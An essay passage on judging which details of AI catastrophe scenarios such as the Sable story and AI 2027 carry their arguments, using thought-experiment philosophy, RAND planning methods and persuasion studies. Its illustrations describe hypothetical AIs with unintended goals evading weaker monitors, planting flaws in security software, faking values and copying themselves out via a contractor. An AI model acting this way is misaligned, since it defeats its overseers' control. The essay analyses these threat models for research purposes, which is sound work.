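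Norton's view seems right for AI scenarios if the question is whether to believe the thesis, since a scene about an imaginary AI can't provide facts about real ones. But people often discover a premise only by working through a particular case. For example, anyone who tries to describe the week after the plague has to decide who keeps the power stations running, which few readers of "a superintelligence would win" would think to ask. So it is a good idea to go through the story before removing its details, and to add any premises its events depend on to the numbered argument.

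### Replacement

Norton describes a good thought experiment as a fixed structure plus a part that we can change freely. In one of Newton's thought experiments, a bucket of water hangs from a rope and spins. Once the water is turning along with the bucket, its surface curves up at the sides. Newton took this as a sign that the water was rotating absolutely, not just relative to the bucket. The bucket's material is a part we can change, since the argument works equally well with wood or leather.

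The replacement test requires the thesis, the role that the detail fills, and a list of alternatives that might fill it. You swap in each alternative and judge how well the argument still supports the thesis. The detail is illustrative if at least one alternative works about as well, and load-bearing if none does. A load-bearing result is provisional, because someone may later think of a better alternative.

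An argument often depends on a claim only to some degree. Suppose an AI needs some way to manage without human workers, and the writer's preferred way has a 60% chance of working while the best alternative has a 20% chance. If the preferred way fails and the writer falls back on the alternative, the thesis is still possible, but this step is only a third as likely as the writer claimed.

A rival should be specific enough that somebody could show it doesn't work, and there should be some reason to believe in it other than the writer's need for a replacement. "The AI would find some other way" fits any role in any story, so if you accept it as a rival, you will never find a load-bearing claim. Robot factories meet both conditions as a rival to nanotechnology, at least for a thesis that allows the AI some years.

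### Variation

When a detail can vary by degree, a test can show more than whether the detail can be replaced. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Intuition Pumps*, remarks that the great works of philosophy have been "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". He calls their vivid thought experiments "intuition pumps", a term that Bookforum's *This Is Your Brain, On* traces to *The Mind's I*, his 1981 book with Douglas Hofstadter. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes Dennett's account of how Hofstadter proposed to check one, which is to treat it as a tool with many settings and "turn all the knobs" to see whether you still have the same intuitions.

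Ernst Mach changed a detail of Newton's bucket experiment that Newton had left alone. He imagined a bucket with walls several leagues thick. Nobody has spun water inside anything so massive, so nobody can be sure that the water would behave in the usual way, and most readers think that Mach blocked Newton's conclusion. The thickness of the walls may therefore matter to Newton's argument, although the bucket's material does not.

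To run the variation test on a scenario, you move one element through its realistic range of values, hold everything else fixed, and note where, if anywhere, your judgement of the thesis changes. If your judgement never changes, the element is illustrative. If it does change, the point where it changes shows roughly how much of the element the thesis needs. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) gives a reason to work this way. It argues that a good logical form can't by itself justify a thought experiment, even by Norton's own standards, and favours assessing thought experiments more as we assess laboratory experiments, where researchers routinely change one condition at a time.

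Varying a detail of a scenario can mislead if the change is taken too far. In one of Norton's examples, a helicopter's rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v*, which gives a lift of *mv*. A rotor twice as wide that turns half as fast moves twice as much air at half the speed, so the lift is 2*m* × *v*/2, which is still *mv*. Repeating this forever seems to give an infinitely wide rotor that lifts the helicopter without turning. But a rotor that doesn't turn gives no lift, so a conclusion that holds at every step fails at the limit. The same problem could affect arguments that imagine a present-day AI getting smarter by small steps until it is a superintelligence, whether they predict that it will stay friendly or keep cheating.

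Changing one detail at a time can also hide a load-bearing claim. Suppose a plane can fly on either of its two engines. It still flies if you switch off only the left one or only the right one, so you would conclude that neither engine matters. To catch this, you have to change details together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A story with eight details has 28 pairs and 256 combinations in all.

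The remaining problem is that your judgement, which this test measures, may stay the same for reasons unrelated to the story. Harms, who already expected catastrophe, found that his changes to *AI 2027* made no difference to the big picture. A reader who started out sure that AI is harmless would find the same.

### Comparison

You can also compare several stories that reach the same ending and keep only the steps that appear in all of them. The AI works in hiding in the Sable story, as a trusted adviser to governments in *AI 2027*, and almost without people in *AGI Ruin*. In all three, the AI has goals that nobody intended, people fail to stop it while it still depends on them, and it acquires machinery that it can run without them. The sudden jump in ability, China's theft of the model, and the months of hiding are each missing from at least one story, so none of them is necessary to the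 shared ending.

A step that appears in many stories is more likely to matter if the writers arrived at it independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* discusses a similar argument in biology. Researchers can detect certain dense bodies in blood platelets with both light and electron microscopes, which use very different physical processes. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if both showed the same bodies and they weren't there. The agreement is weaker evidence, however, if somebody adjusted one instrument to reproduce the other's output.

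Writers of AI scenarios read and review each other's work, so the steps their scenarios share mainly reflect assumptions the writers have in common. Some of the agreement may also come from the genre, since thrillers usually need a villain with a goal.

It helps to include a story with a different ending. Norton collects pairs of thought experiments that reach opposite conclusions, and one pair starts from Einstein's rotating disc. In 1919 Joseph Petzold treated the disc as a set of nested rings. Each ring shrinks around its circumference but not across, so the circumference should be *less* than π times the diameter. At least one of the two arguments must contain a false premise or a bad inference, and you find it by looking at where they differ. In Einstein's version the measuring rods shrink, and in Petzold's the disc itself shrinks.

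*AI 2027* provides two scenarios to compare, since its endings diverge at the committee's decision about Agent-4. The better ending also requires OpenBrain to align a new system within a few months. A reader who thinks that can't be done will expect both branches to end badly, so for that reader the committee scene is illustrative.

### Four changes to Sable

The video version of the Sable story is a rare case of someone other than the original writers changing a scenario and publishing a list of the changes. AI in Context lists eight, each with a quotation from the book and a reason. The reason is always simplicity, similarity to current AI, or both, and AI in Context says the changes are not meant to criticize the book's realism. Four of the changes show what the tests can do.

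The first difference is how the AI reasons. In the book it reasons mostly in vectors (lists of 16,384 numbers), and in the video it reasons in words. Yudkowsky and Soares had Sable reason in vectors because research in late 2024 had begun to suggest that AIs could do more this way. If vectors only make the AI more capable, better training might make up for their absence, and the AI could still take over. But vectors are also harder for people to read than words, so the AI in the video needs some other way to avoid being stopped, which makes its success less likely but not impossible.

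The video also has many separate copies where the book has one mind. The book compares Sable to 200,000 brains that share memories, rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. Separate copies would have to spend effort keeping each other informed, but large groups of people manage that too. The overnight jump from safe to dangerous, which parallel scaling provided, is harder to replace. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of sources from 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit behind the channel, cites the results of OpenAI's o1 model on a set of reasoning puzzles as an example of a single run that yielded huge progress. So the video's makers dropped parallel scaling but still thought that a jump needed some support, though a better score on puzzles is weak support for a jump from safe to dangerous.

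The AI in the video could lose its long-term memory and still have a way to keep what it learns, because it can also retrain itself. Long-term memory therefore looks easy to remove, though simplicity is the only reason on the list for leaving it out. If the AI had neither ability and couldn't keep notes, it would have trouble carrying out a plan that takes months.

The amount of thinking Sable does can be tested by reducing it and checking whether the escape is still plausible. Sable produces a hundred vectors per second on each of 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours, or more than a trillion in total. The book says that if each vector were worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all. With a thousandth as many vectors, Sable would still do fourteen years of human thinking in a night, which is probably enough to plan an escape. With a millionth as many,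 it would do about five days' worth. An escape within one night would then be much less plausible, although a slower AI might manage it over some weeks. The exact number is therefore illustrative, but the general scale matters to any thesis about speed.

| In the book | In the video | Thesis: an AI could take over | Thesis: an AI could become dangerous overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks in vectors | Thinks in words | Illustrative | Illustrative, if thinking in words is fast enough |
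| One mind on 200,000 GPUs | Many separate copies | Illustrative | Load-bearing, unless something else causes the jump |
| Long-term memory | Left out | Illustrative, if the AI can keep what it learns in another way | Illustrative, since one night may not require it |
| A trillion vectors in a night | Less thinking | Illustrative, if the AI has more time | Load-bearing, though a thousandth of it might do |

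These verdicts would be different for the video's own thesis, that more capable versions of present technology might be enough to get us into danger. The way the AI reasons is illustrative in the book but load-bearing in the video, because the video's thesis would lose most of its support if its AI turned out to need vectors to be dangerous.

The video changes eight of the book's details at once, which avoids the problem of the two engines for the book's versions of those details. If the ending is still credible, it can't depend on any combination of them. However, none of the eight changes is to the AI's goals. If Sable wanted what Galvanic meant it to want, it would have no reason to leave, and the story would no longer work. The retelling gives no information about how likely the unintended goals are.

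### Choosing the essential parts afterwards

All four tests are easy to abuse. A writer can apply the replacement test only after their virus example has failed, find an alternative, and claim that the virus was never essential. Philosophers have encountered this problem in the history of science.

Scientific realists believe that the success of our best theories is a good reason to think they are at least roughly true. Their opponents answer that many successful theories, such as the theory that light travels through a material called the ether, turned out to be badly wrong. The realists Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos reply that only some parts of those theories produced the successes, and only those parts deserved belief. Kitcher calls these parts "working posits", as opposed to idle ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the suspicion that realists are "rationalizing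 post hoc" by calling a part crucial when they can see that later scientists kept it.

P. Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, demands criteria that people could have applied at the time. He also shows that it isn't enough to make the judgement early, because eminent scientists misjudged their own theories while those theories were still in use:

- James Clerk Maxwell insisted that energy on its way from one body to another must be in some material substance, so that waves of light needed an ether. Physicists now believe in the waves without the ether.
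- August Weismann argued in 1892 that because the cells of a body differ, they must contain different hereditary material. Biologists now think that nearly all of them contain the same DNA.
- Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of heat without a special fluid that pushes particles apart. Physicists now explain heat by the motion of molecules.

These scientists had no failed detail to excuse. They all called something essential when it was replaceable, because they couldn't imagine the replacement. This suggests that the replacement test is more reliable for showing that a detail is replaceable than for showing that it is essential. Finding a rival that works shows that the detail can be replaced, but failing to find one may only show a lack of imagination. A critic who says that no AI could take over without nanotechnology should remember Maxwell, as should a writer who says that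 nothing short of perfect alignment could save us.

Lyons (2009), in *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate*, defends Psillos against the charge of hindsight by pointing out that Psillos did state a criterion. A hypothesis was essential to a successful prediction if the prediction follows with it, doesn't follow without it, and no other available hypothesis could take its place. A substitute counts only if it fits the rest of the theory and wasn't invented just to yield the prediction. This is the removal test followed by the replacement test. If "available" means available when the scientists made the prediction, they could have applied the criterion themselves without knowing any later science.

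But Lyons also finds that Psillos never applied this criterion in his own case studies. Psillos looked at which parts had survived and which the scientists had said they believed. Lyons also thinks the criterion is too vague to use, because it doesn't specify when a rival counts as available or how many other successes the rival may lose. He adds that the existence of a substitute has no bearing on whether the original hypothesis contributed to the prediction.

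That last objection applies to scenarios too. Readers who found nanotechnology convincing in 2022 still have to judge robot factories separately.

So the reply to Stanford succeeds in principle, but only for people who run the test in advance. Before any critic responds, a scenario's writer would have to state the thesis, say which claims it depends on, and name rivals to the other claims. If the claim about the virus then fails and a rival was already listed, nobody can complain that the writer invented the rival to save the thesis. If a claim marked as essential fails, the writer should become less confident in the thesis. A writer who marks every claim as illustrative to avoid this admits that the story gives the thesis no support. The writer's verdicts might still be wrong, as Maxwell's was, but Stanford could show Maxwell's error because Maxwell had written his verdict down.

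By this standard, the list for the Sable video came too late to test the book. 80,000 Hours links to three critiques of the book, so the video's makers probably knew what critics disliked about it. Their verdict on vectors may well be right, but it has to be judged on its merits, without credit for foresight.

Critics can also say in advance what a finding would imply. Before he read his first paper on diamond mechanosynthesis, titotal could have written down which thesis he would consider damaged if the machines proved infeasible, and by how much. His readers could then have debated that judgment before debating the chemistry.

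## Ways of labelling the parts, and whether readers heed them

Writers of AI scenarios have improvised ways to mark in advance which claims a thesis depends on. They have no agreed format, and hardly anyone seems to have proposed one, even after the long argument over *AI 2027*. Military planners and intelligence analysts have the same problem and have used fixed procedures for decades. It is less clear that readers take any notice of labels.

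### From disclaimers to numbered premises

The easiest label to write is a general disclaimer. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that their story "arbitrarily follows one route among many". The warning is honest, but it applies equally to the bagpipes and to Sable's unintended goals, and their argument depends only on the goals. Readers learn that some details don't matter, but not which ones, so they can't tell which claims to check.

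Putting the argument and the story in separate parts is better, because the writer then commits to the argument. Anyone who wants to refute Yudkowsky and Soares knows to start with Part I. But readers still have to work out which scene goes with which chapter, and a critic who finds a scene absurd can't easily tell whether that weakens a chapter's argument.

Notes beside each element can supply that link. The book's website does this for some of Sable's story, as do the expandable notes in *AI 2027*. Most of these notes explain why the authors chose something or find it plausible. They rarely explain what would follow if it were false, which is what a critic most needs to know. The look of the whole document can also weaken the effect of notes. One critic of *AI 2027* told its authors that more disclaimers would not have helped, because the document's academic and precise appearance contradicts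 them.

Numbered premises do without the story. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines the case for catastrophe in three steps, roughly as follows:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. What goal-directed systems want will probably be about as bad, for humans, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

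Grace lists the reasons for each step, looks for gaps, and describes what the world might look like if each gap matters. For example, she thinks companies may prefer AIs that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable over AIs that would do anything to raise Walmart's profits. In that case we would see many AIs that plan and forecast but don't "build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains". Unlike most scenarios, these short ones depict a premise failing, so readers can compare them with events.

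Some of her descriptions are easier to check than others. If the pressure towards goal-directed AI is weak, she expects that training will never have produced an agent unexpectedly, and one clear case would count against that. If AIs easily learn human values, she expects them to care about what we train them to care about, "as far as we can tell". This is harder to check because an AI that was only pretending to care would look the same, a possibility she discusses.

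Grace's outline has no probabilities. Carlsmith gave some in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, where he estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2070 from six premises. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that can plan, act on their plans and understand their situation: 65%.
- People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
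- Some of those in use do seek power in this way, with serious effects: 65%.
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
- That outcome is a catastrophe for humanity's whole future: 95%.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%. This format lets two people find where they disagree. Someone who gives the third premise 80% instead of 40%, and accepts the rest, should put the total at about 10%. A critic can see which number to dispute and how much it affects the total, even though no experiment will show that 40% was right.

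A writer can also tell several stories with the same thesis. The three alternative openings on Yudkowsky and Soares's website show that their thesis doesn't depend on the opening they chose. However, stories that all rely on one assumption can't test it. A planning method from RAND offers a way to write stories that test such an assumption.

### Assumption-Based Planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan thirty years ahead. The Army had been extending existing trends to get a picture of the future, and the RAND team thought trends were a poor guide in very uncertain times. Their method starts from a plan that somebody has already made. Dewar illustrates it with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant's patio:

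1. List the assumptions. The planner assumes, among other things, that both people are free on Friday, that the restaurant has a table outside, and that the weather will be good.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The other person's availability is load-bearing, since there is no dinner without it. It is vulnerable on a first date but fairly safe if the dinner is for a spouse's birthday.
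3. Set signposts, which are events that would show an assumption to be failing. A forecast of rain that evening is a signpost for the patio.
4. Plan shaping actions to make an assumption more likely to hold, such as phoning ahead to reserve the table.
5. Plan hedging actions to prepare for its failure. If the car is unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

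The test for a load-bearing assumption comes from a 1993 report that Dewar wrote with three colleagues. They called an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and it had spent a lot of money and effort preparing to do so. But this assumption was not important in their sense, because the Army would have kept the same plans if it had to fight alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was important. Whether an assumption is vulnerable depends on how far ahead you are planning, because almost anything could change eventually.

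The team read the Army's draft concept for future operations, talked to its writers, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, of which the Army had stated 15 and left 8 unstated. In their 1993 report, the team printed nine as examples and admitted that, in retrospect, only the unstated ones in that sample were arguably important. This is a single case, and the team made the judgement themselves. But it is a warning to anyone who asks an author to label their own scenario, because an author will naturally label the claims on the page.

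Dewar's dinner also has an unstated assumption, that the guest can eat seafood, which the planner may never have thought to ask about. To find such assumptions, Dewar recommends showing the list to somebody new with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." People who see something obvious missing will then add it.

Some of the method needs changing for scenarios, because planners usually want their assumptions to hold, while people who warn of a catastrophe hope theirs will fail. The 1993 report allows for this by defining a shaping action as one that either prevents an assumption from failing or causes it to fail. A list of the load-bearing claims in a disaster story therefore also shows where people might prevent the disaster. If the story depends on two governments racing each other, for instance, a treaty between them is a shaping action.

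The RAND team recommend hedging by imagining a plausible world in which an assumption has failed and asking what you would wish you had done. An organisation that expects superintelligence within a year of automated AI research could write a story in which superintelligence takes ten years to follow, then check whether its work would still be useful. Doing this for each load-bearing claim produces a set of stories in which a different assumption fails each time.

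There is little evidence about how well the method works. Dewar says it is hard to count the surprises it has prevented, and the 1993 report says that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method is effective. In one of Dewar's examples, from late 2000, his team told a manufacturing company that it seemed to be assuming the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback, but agreed to consider a downturn. The method had found a real weakness, but the market fell before the company had got very far in addressing it.

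### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts have a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes it as a systematic effort to state and question the assumptions behind an analyst's reasoning. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary, the analysts write out their current judgement where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or not, that must be true for the judgement to hold, and challenge each one. Another guide, also titled *Key Assumptions Check*, recommends bringing in outsiders and sorting the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

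"Must be true" serves the same purpose as "load-bearing" in Dewar's method. Sorting assumptions by support differs slightly from looking for vulnerable ones, because an assumption can be well supported today and still fail in ten years. The check also leaves out shaping and hedging, presumably because analysts advise on policy but don't make it.

*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets standards for all US intelligence analysis and requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions. Their reports should also explain how far a judgement depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change how uncertain the judgement is. Writers of AI scenarios could easily do the same. After a scene in which an AI deceives its monitors, for example, a writer could state which thesis depends on the deception and what test results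 would make them doubt it.

These procedures are popular, but hardly anyone has tested them. Artner and colleagues found that intelligence agencies had greatly increased their use of structured techniques after the failures over Iraqi weapons, without systematically checking whether the techniques improved analysis. The few experiments tested related techniques, with mixed results. In one study of military analysts, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments and had little effect in the other. Some research on devil's advocates found that arguing against a favoured hypothesis could make people more confident in it, so listing objections may not make a writer more modest.

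People may also disagree about whether an analyst has met the standard. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, reports two controlled experiments that found practical limits on how reliably people can apply the directive's criteria. Readers of a scenario would probably have similar trouble agreeing on whether a claim is load-bearing.

### Five labelled sentences

Suppose a writer's main thesis is "If AI companies hand most of their research to AI systems, at least one company will probably lose control of such a system." The writer also holds a thesis about timing, that this could happen by 2035. They illustrate both with a very short scenario:

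1. In March 2031, a company called Larkspur hands most of its research to Petrel, its newest AI.
2. Training has given Petrel a goal nobody intended, which is to keep its own experiments running.
3. Older AIs monitor Petrel's work, but they miss the flaws that it plants in Larkspur's security software.
4. Petrel hires a contractor in Lisbon, who copies its files to rented computers.
5. Larkspur's directors later see signs of sabotage, but a rival is only a month behind, so they keep Petrel running.

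The labels could look like this:

| Sentence | Thesis served, and role | Grounds | Effect if false | Observable sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The handover | Timing: gives a date to the condition in the main thesis | Trends in how much research AIs do | Timing is weaker; the main thesis is unaffected | The AIs' share of research stops growing for several years |
| 2. The unintended goal | Main: gives the AI a reason to escape | Arguments about training; tests on present systems | The main thesis loses most of its support | Researchers learn to read AIs' goals and keep finding the intended ones |
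| 3. The monitors' failure | Main: removes the most obvious safeguard | Tests in which AIs hide flaws from weaker monitors | The main thesis is much weaker | Monitors catch nearly all planted flaws, even those by stronger AIs |
| 4. The contractor | Main: one way to get the files out | None for the contractor; security tests for escape in general | No effect if a stolen password or a hidden transfer would do | Skilled testers can't get the files out by any method |
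| 5. The directors' decision | Main: stops the company from recovering | How companies have responded to past warnings | Somewhat weaker, since more companies would recover in time | Companies repeatedly shut down their best AIs despite close rivals |

The table is duller than the story but more useful to a critic. Someone who knows that Lisbon contractors don't work that way can see that this objection is minor, while someone who studies monitoring can see that an objection in their own field is more serious. The writer has also named two substitutes for the contractor in advance.

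Sentence 2 needs two labels. The thesis depends on Petrel having some unintended goal that escaping would serve, but the specific goal of keeping its experiments running is illustrative. Since one sentence can make several claims, each claim needs its own label.

Labelling every sentence misses assumptions that the story depends on but leaves unstated. The escaped copy has to pay for its computers and avoid being noticed, or Larkspur could regain control by asking the computers' owner to switch them off. No sentence in the story states that the copy can do both, so the table has no row for it.

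A larger gap is that the story is about one company, while the thesis is about at least one of many. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of ending up with an unintended goal, the monitors then have a 40% chance of failing, and the directors then have a 50% chance of carrying on. If the AI can always find a way out, the risk for one company is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. With ten such companies whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which justifies "probably". But if all ten use the same training methods and monitors, and have similar directors, they may nearly all succeed or fail together, and the chance is then not much more than 10%. Independence is therefore load-bearing for this thesis, but it appears in neither the story nor the labels.

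### Whether readers heed the labels

Readers of detailed stories may need help. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who devised the Linda problem, reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Another judged how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland *and* relations to be suspended. The second group gave a higher probability, although the combined event can't happen without the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

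Writing scenarios can have a similar effect. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. They also cite the reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several possible futures, not to predict one. Yudkowsky and Soares could give the same reply about Sable. It would be harder to give for *AI 2027*, whose goal was predictive accuracy.

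The best-known test of whether a label changes a story's effect is in Green and Brock's *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They gave 97 undergraduates a nine-page story, "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Some students read in bold print at the top that it was a short story from an Ohio fiction magazine and that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. The others read that it was a report of recent events from an Ohio newspaper. All then answered questions about how common stabbings are, how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, and whether the world is just.

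The students' answers did not differ reliably with the label. Of the 95 students whose answers counted, 32 misremembered the label or didn't know what it was. Among those who remembered it correctly, the only difference in beliefs was that those who thought the story was fiction gave higher estimates of how common stabbings are, the opposite of what would be expected.

In a second experiment, with 69 students, Green and Brock printed the label in bold at the top of every page, but 25 students still got the label wrong. Among those who got it right, students told that the story came from a newspaper agreed with it more than those told it was fiction on two of the four measures. For example, the newspaper group scored 51 out of 60 for agreement with "crime doesn't pay", against 39 for the fiction group. Green and Brock counted that belief as consistent with the story because the murderer gained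 nothing. A label may therefore sometimes matter to people who remember it, but these groups were small, and the direction of the effect differed between the two experiments. After two more experiments, with 274 and 258 people, Green and Brock concluded from the whole series that the label generally made no difference to beliefs.

The results are evidence against the idea that a disclaimer cancels a story's influence, but they don't show that labels have no effect. With about 47 people in each group, a fairly substantial true difference of 0.4 standard deviations would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time.

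A fiction label also differs from a label such as "illustrative". A novelist can invent a murder and still describe shopping malls accurately, so students who learned something about malls from a story they knew was fictional weren't necessarily making a mistake. The experiment is therefore most relevant to general disclaimers like the one for the Sable story, and much less relevant to notes that identify which claims a thesis needs.

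How absorbed the students were in the story made more difference than the label. Those who reported being more absorbed tended to agree with the story more. In the second experiment, Green and Brock asked students to circle anything in the story that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, compared with about 10 for the less absorbed half. In the last experiment, Green and Brock used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and agreement with the story fell too, which suggests that the pattern is not only due to sceptical people being harder to absorb.

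Asking readers to do something, such as underline every claim that the thesis needs, might therefore work better than giving them a label. Even this might fail with a gripping story. Some of the students whom Green and Brock told to look for difficult words said that they got caught up in the plot and forgot. If the task works only by making the story less absorbing, it will weaken the influence of the load-bearing parts as much as that of the rest.

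Later research suggests that a fiction label might backfire. In *Fact versus fiction labeling*, Green, Garst and colleagues (2006) gave 392 students a speech described as either a real event or a dramatic creation. The students seemed to examine the speech more critically if they thought it was real, but it was equally persuasive under both labels. If "this is only an illustration" has the same effect, readers will check the scene less carefully and believe its message just as much. That is speculative, because the students read a speech and not a story. Appel and Richter (2007) found that a fictional story's influence on beliefs grew over time, so readers might still hold a belief they took from a scene after forgetting that it was labelled as an illustration.

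No one seems to have published an experiment on labels in AI risk scenarios, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the Larkspur story to three groups, one with no labels, one with a general disclaimer, and one with the table. Half of each group would then read a convincing refutation of the contractor detail, and the other half would read one of the monitors' failure. If the labels work, the first refutation should lower credence in the thesis very little among people who saw the table, and the second should lower it a lot. The gap should be smaller in the other groups. This would be a better test than whether labels make people less worried overall, since a good label should sometimes make a refutation more damaging.

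### What labels cost

A story full of labels is less enjoyable to read, and probably less persuasive if absorption matters as much as Green and Brock found, so writers have a reason to dislike labels. One *AI 2027* author hesitated to add stronger disclaimers because some readers might then dismiss the forecast as useless, when he thought it was informative. Readers lose less than writers do, since they don't benefit from being persuaded by the wrong parts. A writer can keep the labels out of the story by putting them on a separate page, but then many people will read only the story.

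Probabilities can also look more precise than they are. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five figures by 10 percentage points increases the total from 5% to about 12%, and lowering them by the same amount reduces it to about 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise like his third deserves 40% or 50%, so the calculation is too imprecise to separate a 2% risk from a 12% one. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% about a year after he published it. The figures are still useful for finding where people disagree, but a writer should probably give ranges.

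The most serious drawback of a label is that it can protect a weak claim. A writer who marks the virus as illustrative before publication can answer any virologist's objection by pointing to the label, and that answer looks more respectable because the label was there from the start. Naming a plausible substitute helps, but filling in a table can still become what Artner and colleagues call a box-checking exercise, in which the writer completes every cell without thinking hard about any of them.

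It would help if someone other than the writer did part of the labelling. RAND's team drew up a list of the Army's assumptions from its documents, then agreed a final version with the people who had written those documents. A scenario's author and a critic could likewise each label the same text separately and publish the claims they label differently. For the Sable story, those claims would almost certainly have included parallel scaling.
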